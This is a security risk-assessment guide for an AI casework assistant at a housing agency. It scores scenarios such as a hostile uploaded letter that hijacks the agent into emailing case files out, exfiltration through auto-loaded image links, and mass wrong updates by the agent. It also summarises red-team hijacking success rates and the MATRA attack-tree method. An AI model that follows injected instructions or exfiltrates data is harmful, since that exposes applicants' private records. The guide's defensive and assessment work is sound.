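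The agency could ask for confirmation only before the assistant changes an income, a bank account or a contact address. If that reduced confirmations to two a day and still covered all the malicious updates, about one confirmation in 670 would involve a malicious update, instead of one in 10,000. Caseworkers would also have more time for each. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For a change to an income, the confirmation should show the old value, the new value and the document the new value came from, all taken directly from the systems involved and not from the model's summary. Approval before an email is sent comes too late to prevent the assistant from showing a caseworker a file they have no right to see.

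*Separating planning from untrusted data* means splitting the agent's work between two models. One sees only the caseworker's request and decides which tools to use and in what order. The other reads the applicant's documents but has no tools, and can only return values for fixed fields, such as an income in euros. Ordinary software then inserts these values into the plan. An applicant's letter could still make the second model return a false income, but it couldn't make the agent send an email that wasn't in the plan.

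Van hamme and colleagues recommend, among other controls, using separate models to plan and execute tasks. This separation provides protection that doesn't depend on the executing model recognising an attack. However, it suits only tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as "enter the income from this payslip". It doesn't suit "read this letter and do whatever is necessary", because the plan depends on the letter. The agency could use the separated design for routine updates and give the assistant no permission to write or send anything when it handles open-ended requests.

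For an analyst who uses ITSRM², these are the nearest MAGERIT entries.

| Threat | Property | Nearest MAGERIT entry | What the entry fails to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider steers an agent with legitimate rights | Confidentiality and integrity | Abuse of access privileges | The person behind the abuse has no account, and the account's holder is a program |
| Stolen token or key | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Impersonation of a user | The thief bypasses the model and its filters, and may have found the token at a supplier |
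| Tool or description altered after approval | Integrity and confidentiality | Manipulation of programs | New text can redirect the agent even if every program stays the same |
| Destructive mistake by the agent | Integrity and availability | User errors | The agent can repeat an error across thousands of records, with rights that its user may not have |
| Harmful combination of permissions | Confidentiality and integrity | Configuration errors | Each setting is as its administrator intended |

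## Scoring the risks and choosing treatments

The housing agency has found more possible scenarios than it can treat at once, so it needs to rank them. Four of them, two attacks and two events without an attacker, serve as examples here. As in ITSRM², the risk is the threat level times the consequence, but the calculation is an illustration and does not reproduce the official ITSRM² tables. Both factors run from 1 to 10 here, which makes the highest possible score 100 instead of the 50 in ITSRM², so these scores don't fit the ITSRM² risk bands.

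The agency scores the consequence as the value it has already given to the affected primary asset. It wrote its own scale for the threat level so that two analysts who both enter a 6 mean the same thing.

| Threat level | Event without an attacker | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Every month or more often | Anyone could do it with published instructions |
| 7–8 | About once a year | A patient member of the public could do it |
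| 5–6 | Every two to six years | It takes a skilled person |
| 3–4 | Every 7 to 20 years | It takes skill and a foothold inside the agency or a partner organisation |
| 1–2 | Less often | Several security measures would have to fail |

### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Primary asset and property | Supporting asset | Threat × consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile letter leads the agent to email case files out | Case files, confidentiality | Permission to send email | 8 × 8 | 64 |
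| A supplier's model change shifts decisions | Deciding applications, integrity | Language model | 6 × 8 | 48 |
| The agent wrongly updates many cases | Case files, integrity | Permission to update a case | 5 × 7 | 35 |
| Someone copies the vector store | Case files, confidentiality | Vector store | 4 × 8 | 32 |

Anyone who applies for housing support can upload a letter, and the agent can read every case and email any address without confirmation. The agency therefore rates the hostile letter at 8. It stops short of 9 because applicants can't see the assistant's replies or choose when it retrieves their letter. One email might contain only a few files, but the agent can send any number of emails, so the consequence is the full 8 for the confidentiality of the case files.

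The supplier can replace the language model without notice. The agency expects about three new versions a year and guesses that one in six would noticeably shift draft decisions. That makes $3 \times 1/6 = 0.5$ such changes a year, or one every two years, which gives a likelihood score of 6. The consequence score is 8 because the shift would affect every application until somebody noticed.

To estimate the likelihood of wrong updates, the agency ran a trial with 200 fictional requests that each concerned several cases, such as a rent increase for all tenants of one landlord. The assistant picked the wrong cases in two of them. Caseworkers make about 25 such requests a year, so the agency expects $25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$ serious errors a year, or one every four years, and enters a 5. Because the trial produced only two errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12% to 3.6%,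 which corresponds to a range from one serious error every 33 years to almost one a year. The consequence is 7, the value of the case files for integrity.

An attacker must first get inside the agency's network to copy the vector store. Copying it is then easy, because any office computer can connect to the database and one of the database's ports requires no login. The threat level is 4. The consequence is 8 because the store holds readable text from about 10,000 case files.

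### One treatment for each

| Scenario | Treatment | Before | After | Factor reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile letter | Approved recipients only | 8 × 8 = 64 | 3 × 8 = 24 | Threat |
| Model change | Pinned version with regression tests | 6 × 8 = 48 | 2 × 8 = 16 | Threat |
| Wrong updates | One case per call, with undo | 5 × 7 = 35 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Consequence |
| Copied vector store | Authentication and network limits | 4 × 8 = 32 | 2 × 8 = 16 | Threat |

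The email tool can now send messages only to a list of landlords, employers and other agencies whose addresses staff have checked. Applicants aren't on the list, so caseworkers write to them without the agent. An attacker now needs access to a mailbox on the list, which lowers the threat level to 3. A leaked file would be as sensitive as before, so the consequence stays at 8.

The application requests a fixed version of the model by number. Before any switch, staff run *regression tests*, in which they give the new version a fixed set of fictional applications and compare its drafts with those of the old one. This lowers the threat level to 2, but not to 1, because the tests can miss a shift. If the new version would change 1% of decisions (100 in 10,000 cases), the chance that none of 300 test applications reveals it is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

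The update tool now accepts one case per call and keeps the earlier value of every field so that staff can restore it. The model misreads requests as often as before, so the threat level remains 5, but the consequence falls from 7 to 2. Most of that reduction comes from the undo function, because an agent can call a tool a hundred times in a row. The undo function in turn helps only if somebody notices the error before the agency acts on the wrong figures, so caseworkers also get a daily list of changes to their cases. (The one-case limit arguably makes a mass error less likely too. The agency counts the whole treatment under consequence so that it doesn't take credit for it twice.)

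The vector store now requires a login on every port and accepts connections only from the assistant's server and one administrator's computer. A thief who got past both measures could still read the same passages, so only the threat level falls, from 4 to 2.

An analyst who uses ITSRM² would enter these reductions as mitigation factors. The list of approved recipients, for example, cuts the threat level by $1 - 3/8 = 62.5\%$.

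After treatment, the hostile letter still ranks first. Wrong updates drop from third to last, and the vector store rises from last to joint second, although its risk has halved. Small differences in such a ranking mean little, because one more point of threat would have raised the vector store's score before treatment from 32 to 40, above the 35 for wrong updates.

The agency also doesn't have to treat the risks in ranked order. An administrator could probably set up the logins and network limits in an afternoon, so the agency should do that first, even though the scenario initially ranked last.

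Suppose the agency's threshold for accepting a risk is 20. Only the hostile letter still scores above it. The agency could avoid the risk by withdrawing the permission to send email, or lower the consequence by limiting the agent to the case the caseworker has open. An insurer could share the costs of a leak, but the applicants' details would still be exposed. If the head of casework prefers to accept the risk at its score of 24, the agency should record that decision and the reason in the register.

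### How MATRA scores a scenario

Van hamme and colleagues use a different method, MATRA, to set risk levels. It adapts NIST's guide to risk assessments and uses attack trees, which break an unwanted outcome down into the steps that lead to it. The OpenClaw case study starts with the booking platform's seven assets, which range from API credentials to end users.

The analyst asks the system's owner how badly the business would suffer if a given threat source compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Low* means limited harm and a quick recovery. *Moderate* means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort. *High* means major disruption or losses, with a long recovery or none. In the case study, this produced nine impact scenarios. Eight were high, and one, the poisoning of the agent's long-term memory, was moderate.

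Van hamme and colleagues then chose four threat sources: a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with capability between those two, and accidents. They left out sources with no credible motive or no way to reach the system.

In the tree for the theft of customer data, the root is the impact scenario, in which customer records leave the production database. Below it are two *objectives*, manipulating the model and getting the data out, and the attacker has to achieve both. Each objective has one or more *techniques*, such as indirect prompt injection, and each technique has *vectors*, the concrete ways to use it in this system. A malicious customer could hide instructions in an attachment to a support email. The data could then leave through a command-line transfer program, an email, an image address that the chat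 program Telegram loads automatically, or a link that the developer has to click.

For each vector, the analyst judges how well the attacker's capability matches the skill required and how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. A matrix combines the two judgements into one likelihood. For example, a moderate match and a high chance of success give a high likelihood. Attacker capability does not apply to accidents, so the analyst instead estimates how likely the model is to make the error on its own.

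Within an objective, the analyst takes the highest likelihood, on the assumption that attackers choose the easiest path. Across objectives, the analyst takes the lowest of these results, because the attack fails if any objective fails. For a scenario with objectives $o$ and vectors $v$, the likelihood is

$$L = \min_{o}\ \max_{v \in o} L(v)$$

If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact. MATRA labels a risk score of 3 as moderate, 6 as high and 9 as very high.

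| Impact scenario | Threat source | Controls | Likelihood × impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Default | High × high | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Sandbox | High × high | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Email allow-list and output cleaning as well | Low × high | 3 |
| Database records corrupted | Accident | Default | Moderate × high | 6 |
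| Database records corrupted | Accident | Read-only database role | Low × high | 3 |
| Booking platform overloaded | Competitor | Default | High × high | 9 |
| Booking platform overloaded | Competitor | Limits on database queries | Low × high | 3 |

The sandbox reduced the likelihood to low only for the transfer program. Email and the image address stayed at high, so the easiest way out was as easy as before and the risk remained at 9. The allow-list and output cleaning reduced the likelihood to low for every way out. Manipulating the model was still highly likely, but the objective with the lowest likelihood now determined the result.

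For the corrupted database, the weakest link was at first the model's own error, which Van hamme and colleagues rated moderately likely. A read-only role made a harmful write unlikely, even though the model was no more accurate, and the risk fell from 6 to 3. The starting score of 6 is somewhat cautious because MATRA uses the highest impact rating across all threat sources. The owner rated the impact of accidental corruption as moderate and that of deliberate corruption as high. With a moderate impact, the accident would have scored 4 and fallen to 2.

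The housing agency's score of 24 covers only the email route. If the agency's chat window loads images from outside addresses, an attacker can still use a hostile letter to extract case data that way. Under MATRA's easiest-path rule, limiting email to approved recipients would then not lower the score. The agency has to close the image route before it tells management that the risk to the case files has fallen.

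Van hamme and colleagues admit several limits:

- A tree contains only the attacks that the analyst and the threat catalogues know about.
- The likelihoods are expert judgement. Coarse scales and a recorded rating for every node make them easier to check, but data from tests or operation could improve them.
- The rule can underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. They therefore also look at the full set of feasible vectors.
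- They applied MATRA to a single agent. Systems in which agents pass work to each other may need extensions.
- The assessment doesn't cover privacy-specific threats.

Two examples illustrate the third limit. If an attacker can try three independent ways out, each with a 30% chance of success, the easiest has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. The rule can also overestimate. Two independent objectives with a 50% chance each will both succeed only 25% of the time, but the weakest-link rule gives 50%.

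The second limit matters more to anyone citing the results. The analysts expect the controls to produce the fall from 9 to 3, but the case study didn't test this by attacking the system before and after adding them. The case study supports the choice of controls mainly because its reasoning is easy to follow and check.

### One attack in three entries

A hostile letter passes through the vector store, the model and the email permission. An analyst who goes through the register component by component therefore records it three times, as a planted passage, as prompt injection and as a misused permission. If all three entries score 64, a single attack fills the top three places in the ranking and the model change drops from second to fourth.

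Restricting the agent's emails to approved recipients then looks less effective than it is. The restriction would lower the score of the entry under the permission to 24 but leave the other two entries at 64, even though the agent could no longer send the email.

The analyst can find such duplicates by asking whether one incident would make both entries come true. If so, they are one risk and need one score. The agency scores the risk from the letter under the permission to send email, where its treatment applies, and the entries for the store and the model refer to that score. Copying of the vector store remains a separate risk because it can happen without a letter. A letter that puts a false income into a draft decision is also a separate risk, because it harms a different primary asset and restricting email to approved recipients does not reduce it.

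An attack tree makes this mistake less likely because all the steps share one root. Van hamme and colleagues also include only the vectors that are viable in the scenario, partly to prevent double counting when they look at the total exposure.

Analysts can double-count security measures too. Two injection filters that each stop half of all attacks would together stop 75% if their failures were independent, but only 50% if both miss attacks with the same wording.

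### Events without an attacker

The model change and the wrong updates ranked second and third before treatment. Neither involves an attacker, so an assessor who builds scenarios only from lists of attacks would miss both.

Van hamme and colleagues recommend always including accidents as a threat source when an agent can run tools by itself, and assessing them as rigorously as attacks. They argue that an agent with write access, while handling a routine request, can damage data on a scale that usually requires an adversary in conventional systems.

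Accidents also need their own entry because their treatments differ from those for attacks. A hostile letter that raises one applicant's income needs only one call to the update tool, so limiting each call to one case wouldn't hinder it. The undo function would help, but only if somebody noticed the change.

The likelihood of accidents is in some ways easier to estimate. No attacker is adapting to the test, so an error rate measured on realistic requests should hold in use as long as the requests stay similar. The trial of 200 requests was too small, but the agency can easily enlarge it with more fictional cases. Once the assistant is in use, the agency can make a second estimate by counting the updates that caseworkers reverse, though this will be too low because it leaves out errors nobody has found.

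### From red-team results to a threat level

The best available data on attacks often come from *red teams*, who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. They usually report the share of attempts that succeeded. A threat level has to reflect how likely it is that an attack will succeed within a year, which also depends on the number of attempts.

Suppose a test finds that 2% of hostile letters achieve their goal. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success grows quickly:

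| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

The 2% figure applies to one letter, so it does not by itself justify a threat level of 1. To use the table, the agency has to estimate how often its assistant will read hostile text. That is more often than applicants send it, because the assistant searches all passages for every case and can retrieve the same letter repeatedly. Ten hostile letters a year, each read ten times, would result in 100 readings.

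These may not count as 100 separate attempts. Models can respond differently to the same text, but a letter that has failed nine times will probably fail again. If every reading were independent, the agency would face an 87% chance of a leak each year, which scores 7 or 8 on its scale. If each letter either always worked or never did, only the ten letters would count, and the chance would be 18%, which scores 5.

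Measurements suggest that repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed, but by less than if the attempts were independent. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published experiments on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate across five malicious tasks of 57% with one attempt at each and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so some tasks must have resisted repetition far better than others. For example, the average would also be 80% if four attacks always worked eventually and the fifth never did.

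The five tasks behind the average also differed in severity, from sending a harmless email to a multi-step attack that stole a user's largest files, deleted the originals and demanded a ransom. The attack had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against neglecting it because the harm would be so much greater. An assessor should look for the test task closest to the scenario. For the hostile letter, this would be one in which the agent has to find a document and send it to a stranger.

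Test results also depend on how hard the testers tried. In the same experiments, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

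Dziemian and colleagues, with help from CAISI, analysed a more recent and much larger competition. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The participants didn't run out of ideas, which is a reason to expect more attempts to keep bringing more successes. Many of the attack strategies also transferred between tasks and model families, so one published attack could raise the likelihood for many organisations at once.

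The competition's success rate depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it. They had 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. An assessor who compares two red-team reports should check which rate each one gives.

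Unlike housing applicants, participants also saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks within a single turn, and say they don't show how often real attacks occur. No red-team test can measure that frequency, because the organisers decide how many people attack.

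The agency keeps its score of 8 for the hostile letter because an applicant can practise the attack on the same language model at home, and because no existing measure would stop a successful injection from sending an email. A colleague who trusted the 18% figure could justify a 5, which would lower the risk to 40 and rank it below the model change. The register should state the assumed number of attempts next to the score so that others can challenge it.

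### What a reported rise in attacks changes

Reports of real attacks can provide some of the information that red-team tests lack. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post on how organisations can protect themselves. The increase began in September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers are using agent software that security testers originally built for red-team exercises. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

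The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, but the software now searches quickly and exhaustively, learns from its failures and costs little to run. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said the agent found and exploited a flaw after 90 minutes.

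An assessor shouldn't raise every threat level in response. The reported attacks target systems that attackers can reach over the internet, and exploit known flaws, forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. They are most relevant to the vector store. Before November, the agency had rated the copying of the store at 3 because an attacker first needs a foothold in its network. It raised this to 4 because that foothold has become easier to get. "A marked rise" doesn't specify the size of the increase, and one point on the agency's scale can already represent a large difference in frequency, so the news alone wouldn't justify a 6.

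The news is only indirect evidence about the hostile letter, because the NCSC's warning isn't about prompt injection. The model change and the wrong updates have no attacker, so their threat levels stay the same.

In ITSRM², the rise belongs in the ratings for an adversary's power and the easiness of an attack. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The agency can therefore keep its existing ratings for how attractive the case files are to adversaries.

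The same reports help to estimate how effective a treatment is. The NCSC believes that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, which supports the agency's decision to halve the threat level for the vector store after adding logins and network limits. Martin also reports that the attacks are noisy and so fairly easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier, so the agency would be unwise to claim a further reduction for its monitoring.

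Evidence of this kind dates quickly. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were finding many more vulnerabilities but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC announced the marked rise in attacks three weeks later. On 1 December, the NCSC stated in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". An agency that had set its threat levels in October would have had reason to review them twice by Christmas, so each threat level needs a date and a note of the evidence behind it.

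## Keeping the assessment current and checking that it was done well

A date beside a threat level is useful only if someone is responsible for reviewing that level. For the housing agency's assistant, several parties share that responsibility. The supplier can change the language model, the records manager's team fills the vector store, and the head of casework grants the permissions. Each of them can increase a risk that someone else has accepted.

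### Who owns an entry and who accepts a risk

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (European standard EN 304 223, 2025) divides responsibility between three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control data permissions and integrity. One organisation can have several roles. The agency's supplier is a developer, and so is the agency, because it built the application around the model. The agency is also the system operator, and its records manager acts as data custodian for the vector store.

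The supplier maintains the weights and its own servers, but the head of digital services still has to keep the model's register entry correct, including the version, the contract terms and the date of the last tests. It is less clear how the two sides should share the work after an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI. The agency should therefore settle in the contract who reports a version change, who investigates a strange reply and how quickly the supplier hands over its logs.

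Owning a register entry is different from owning a risk. The hostile letter involves three entries, each with a different owner, but the risk needs a single owner. That is the head of casework, who can withdraw the email permission, which the records manager can't do.

The head of casework also owns the risk that a new model version changes decisions, because they answer for those decisions and can tell caseworkers to stop using the drafts. The head of digital services owns the model's entry.

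If two managers disagree, or neither can stop the activity, the decision goes up a level. Only the agency's director can accept a risk scored above 40, but the director may need to see some lower scores too. Suppose the finance and personnel departments each accept a risk of 24 for their own assistants, which run on the same hosted model. Neither manager would notice that one faulty update could disrupt three departments at once. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, recommends combining the risk registers of individual systems into a risk profile for the whole enterprise.

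Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which covers cloud providers and certain other digital services in the EU, is a good model for recording such decisions. It requires these companies to identify who will carry out each treatment and when, and to document why they accept residual risks (copy published by SpringLex, 2024). The housing agency could add an end date and a condition, so that, for example, the head of casework accepts the hostile letter risk at 24 until 31 March 2027, or until the list of approved recipients grows beyond 500 addresses.

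### Changes that should reopen the assessment

An annual review would be too slow for an assistant whose language model may change three times a year. ETSI requires organisations to address the security risks that arise whenever someone adds or updates a setting. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be impractical and is unnecessary, because one changed component accounts for only 12 of the 144 combinations. The analyst reviews those, then follows the dependencies to any other scenarios the change affects.

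| Change | What to test again | How to detect it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Draft decisions, choice of tools, resistance to prompt injection | Compare the version named in each reply with the register; run a weekly accuracy test |
| New document source | Who can write to it, access filter, effect of planted passages | Make the indexing job reject sources that aren't in the register |
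| New embedding model | Search results for typical questions, similarity thresholds, access filter | Check the hash of the weights at every start; embed a fixed sentence every night |
| New tool | What it can reach, and what it allows in combination with the other tools | Compare a hash of the tool list with the approved one |
| Wider permission | Actions that should still fail, tried with a copy of the agent account | Export the access rules every night and compare them with the register |
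| Incident or near miss | The route it took and the measures along that route | Alerts for blocked emails, reversed updates and unusual reading volumes |

The agency can't leave the testing of a new model version to its supplier. ETSI requires both developers and system operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, but only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again. It also suggests that developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces, which would let the agency test a version before caseworkers depend on it.

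A *new document source* matters because it can bring in new authors. If the agency starts indexing emails from landlords, landlords can put text in front of the model. The indexing job can reject an unrecognized source, but it won't detect a change in who can write to an existing one. For instance, if the upload page started accepting documents from people without an account, the data would still arrive from the same place. The owner of each source therefore has to report changes in who can write to it.

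The fixed sentence is an easy way to check the *embedding model*. The agency stores the sentence's embedding once and compares it every night with a fresh one. The same model should produce a cosine similarity very close to 1. A clear drop means the model or its settings have changed. This also works for a hosted embedding model, whose weights the customer can't hash.

For *permissions*, the nightly export should contain all the agent account's effective rights, not just those administrators gave it directly. If somebody adds the account to a group called "senior caseworkers", it gains all the group's rights, but the list of rights given directly to the account stays the same. A nightly comparison can also leave a mistake in place for almost a day, so changes to the update and email permissions should trigger an immediate alert.

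Edits to the system prompt should also be a trigger, because the casework team can make them without code review. ETSI recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts. The agency could run 20 quick tests after every edit and the full set once a month. It should still review the whole assessment once a year, because several small changes can together create a risk that no single change would reveal.

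After an *incident*, the agency should verify and strengthen containment before switching the assistant back on, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises. The advice is voluntary and mainly concerns developers of highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those who deploy them. Staff at the housing agency would upload a harmless test letter that takes the same route as the real one, and reconnect the email tool only once the letter fails.

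The agency needs a broader definition of an incident than the one in that document. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, and that compromises the operator's limits. An action prompted by a hostile letter wouldn't count, because an attacker gave the instruction. The agency should reopen the assessment after any action that went beyond the caseworker's request, whatever the cause, and after attempts that a security measure blocked.

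Blocked attempts are also some of the best evidence for a threat level. The agency had assumed ten hostile letters a year, but if the email tool blocks messages prompted by three different letters in one month, the yearly figure may be closer to 36.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

The reviewer should be someone other than the register's author, and has to look at the running system as well as the register. Reading the register alone is enough to judge whether it is complete and consistent, but not whether it is accurate.

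The quickest check is to compare the register with the live configuration. The reviewer asks an administrator to export the tool list, the agent account's rights, the open database ports, the model version named in a recent reply, and the number of passages from each source. Ideally, the reviewer should watch the export being made, because one prepared in advance may be months old. If the store contains 30,000 passages that belong neither to a case file nor to the guidance, somebody has probably added a source without reopening the assessment.

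The reviewer should also *trace permissions to their approval*, using a sample from the live system, because a sample from the register would miss unregistered permissions. For each permission, the reviewer looks for the register entry, the approval and the approver's name, then checks whether the approved scope matches the live one. ETSI's standard supports this check by requiring organisations to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and to assess the risks of those permissions.

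The list of approved email recipients needs the same check. If it has 400 addresses and nobody approved 40 of them, a random sample of 30 would miss all 40 only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30}$).

A *retrieval test with a low-privilege account* shows whether the assistant enforces access rights. The reviewer creates a fictional case file containing an invented phrase, such as the name of a street that doesn't exist, and lets only one of two test accounts open it. After the nightly indexing run, the reviewer uses both accounts to ask the assistant questions that should lead to the phrase. The phrase has to appear for the permitted account, because otherwise a search that finds nothing would pass the test. It should never appear for the other account.

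The housing agency would currently fail this test because the agent searches with its own rights, so both accounts would receive the passage. The reviewer should then check whether the register includes this scenario and who accepted the risk.

Once the agency has a filter, the number of questions determines how much a clean result proves. If $n$ independent questions produce no leaks, the leak rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 questions. To rule out a rate of 0.2%, the reviewer would need about 1,500 questions, which a script can run overnight.

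The reviewer should then check the dates of the test results. Tests from 15 September would be later than the model version of 1 September, but if the casework team rewrote the system prompt on 10 October, the results describe an assistant that caseworkers no longer use. Each test report should name the versions of the language model, embedding model, system prompt and tool list, and these should match the live system. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system in question.

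Finally, the reviewer should test the measures behind the largest reductions in risk. The agency lowered the consequence of wrong updates from 7 to 2, mainly because staff can undo them. ETSI requires organisations that count human oversight as a risk control to verify the technical measures that support it. The reviewer could plant 20 errors in fictional cases and see how many of the errors caseworkers find in the daily list of changes. If they find only eight, they would not know to undo the other 12, and a consequence of 2 would be hard to defend.

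### Signs of a poor assessment

A reviewer can spot some weaknesses before opening the live system. The most obvious is a register that lists the "AI system" as a single entry. That is reasonable for a first round, but if it is still a single entry after a year, the agency can't tell from the register which permission to withdraw or who should decide.

A threat list that leaves out accidents is also incomplete. The reviewer can test for this by asking what would happen if the agent misunderstood a routine request.

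Assessors sometimes record a supplier assurance in the register as if it were a score, for example, "The supplier is certified under ISO/IEC 27001, threat level 1." The certificate shows that auditors examined how the supplier manages security within a stated scope. It is relevant to break-ins at the supplier, but not to whether the agency's agent can email a case file to a stranger. Assessors should link each assurance to a particular scenario and factor. For instance, a contractual notice period supports a lower threat level for unannounced model changes, and the assessor can say what the level would be without it.

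Residual risks that all fall just below the acceptance threshold deserve a second look, because somebody may have chosen the mitigation factors to get that result. Very low scores throughout are just as suspect, because ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Other bad signs are an entry whose only owner is the supplier, and threat levels that all have the same date although the evidence for them must have arrived at different times.

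To check for missing attacks, a reviewer could use the draft taxonomy of attacks and defences that NIST (2026) released on 9 November, which has a separate index of attacks on agents. The reviewer picks ten entries and asks where the register covers each one, or why it doesn't apply. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the entries may still change. The taxonomy covers deliberate attacks, so it won't help the reviewer find accidents that are missing from the register.

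### Binding duties and guidance

As of early December 2026, several laws and standards are relevant to an inventory of this kind, but few of them require the housing agency to keep one.

| Document | Status | Binding on | What it asks of an inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.9 | 2022 edition | Organisations that seek certification or accept it by contract | Information and associated assets, with owners |
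| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 edition | As above | The data, tools, computing resources and people behind an AI system |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published 14 October 2026 | Nobody (guidance) | Help with identifying what needs protection |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted 8 December 2025 | Organisations that accept it by contract or choose to follow it | All assets, with their dependencies |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Nobody (guidance) | Models, keys, agents, data and permissions |
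| NIST's control overlays | In preparation | Nobody (guidance) | Nothing yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted; applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | No inventory as such, but appropriate cybersecurity |
| Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 | In force since January 2024 | EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies | ICT assets, as part of wider risk management |

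Control 5.9 is the closest match to an asset register. An organisation seeking certification can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its Statement of Applicability, but one with information to protect would struggle to justify having no inventory. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the corresponding standard for managing AI, organisations should document the resources their AI systems use. A certificate under either standard covers the management system and doesn't show that a given assistant is secure.

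ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, less than two months ago. According to its abstract, quoted in the online guide *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard helps organisations identify what needs protection, from training data to models. An assessment from the summer couldn't have used the standard, so the next review should use it.

The ETSI standard is not law, although it often uses the word "shall". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but adoption doesn't make it compulsory. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to it. The standard is still the most useful of these documents to cite in a contract, because its requirements are specific and ETSI has a companion document on how to assess conformance.

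Of the standards and guidance documents in the table, only NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) expressly suggests listing permissions in an inventory, and it does so in its advice on using AI for cyber defence. For the security of AI systems themselves, NIST says that standard inventory practices apply, but warns that AI inside purchased products can be hard to identify. An assessor should therefore be careful about citing the profile as support for registering a casework assistant's permissions.

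The profile isn't final either; NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, gives its status as "Reviewing Comments". The control overlays, which will adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, are further behind. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but so far offers only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

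Article 15 of the AI Act will be binding. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, including against poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead a model. The housing assistant is probably high-risk, because Annex III of the Act covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but the agency can't safely rely on that exemption for an assistant that drafts decisions. The agency is probably the provider as well as the user, since it built the assistant for its own use.

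The obligation was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms it for Annex III. The postponement gives the agency 16 more months to prepare, but does not reduce the chance of a hostile letter in the meantime.

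The AI Act also has a duty that resembles the review triggers. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that providers of high-risk systems must still have a plan and a system for monitoring them after release. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The agency could use its table of triggers as a first draft of the monitoring plan.

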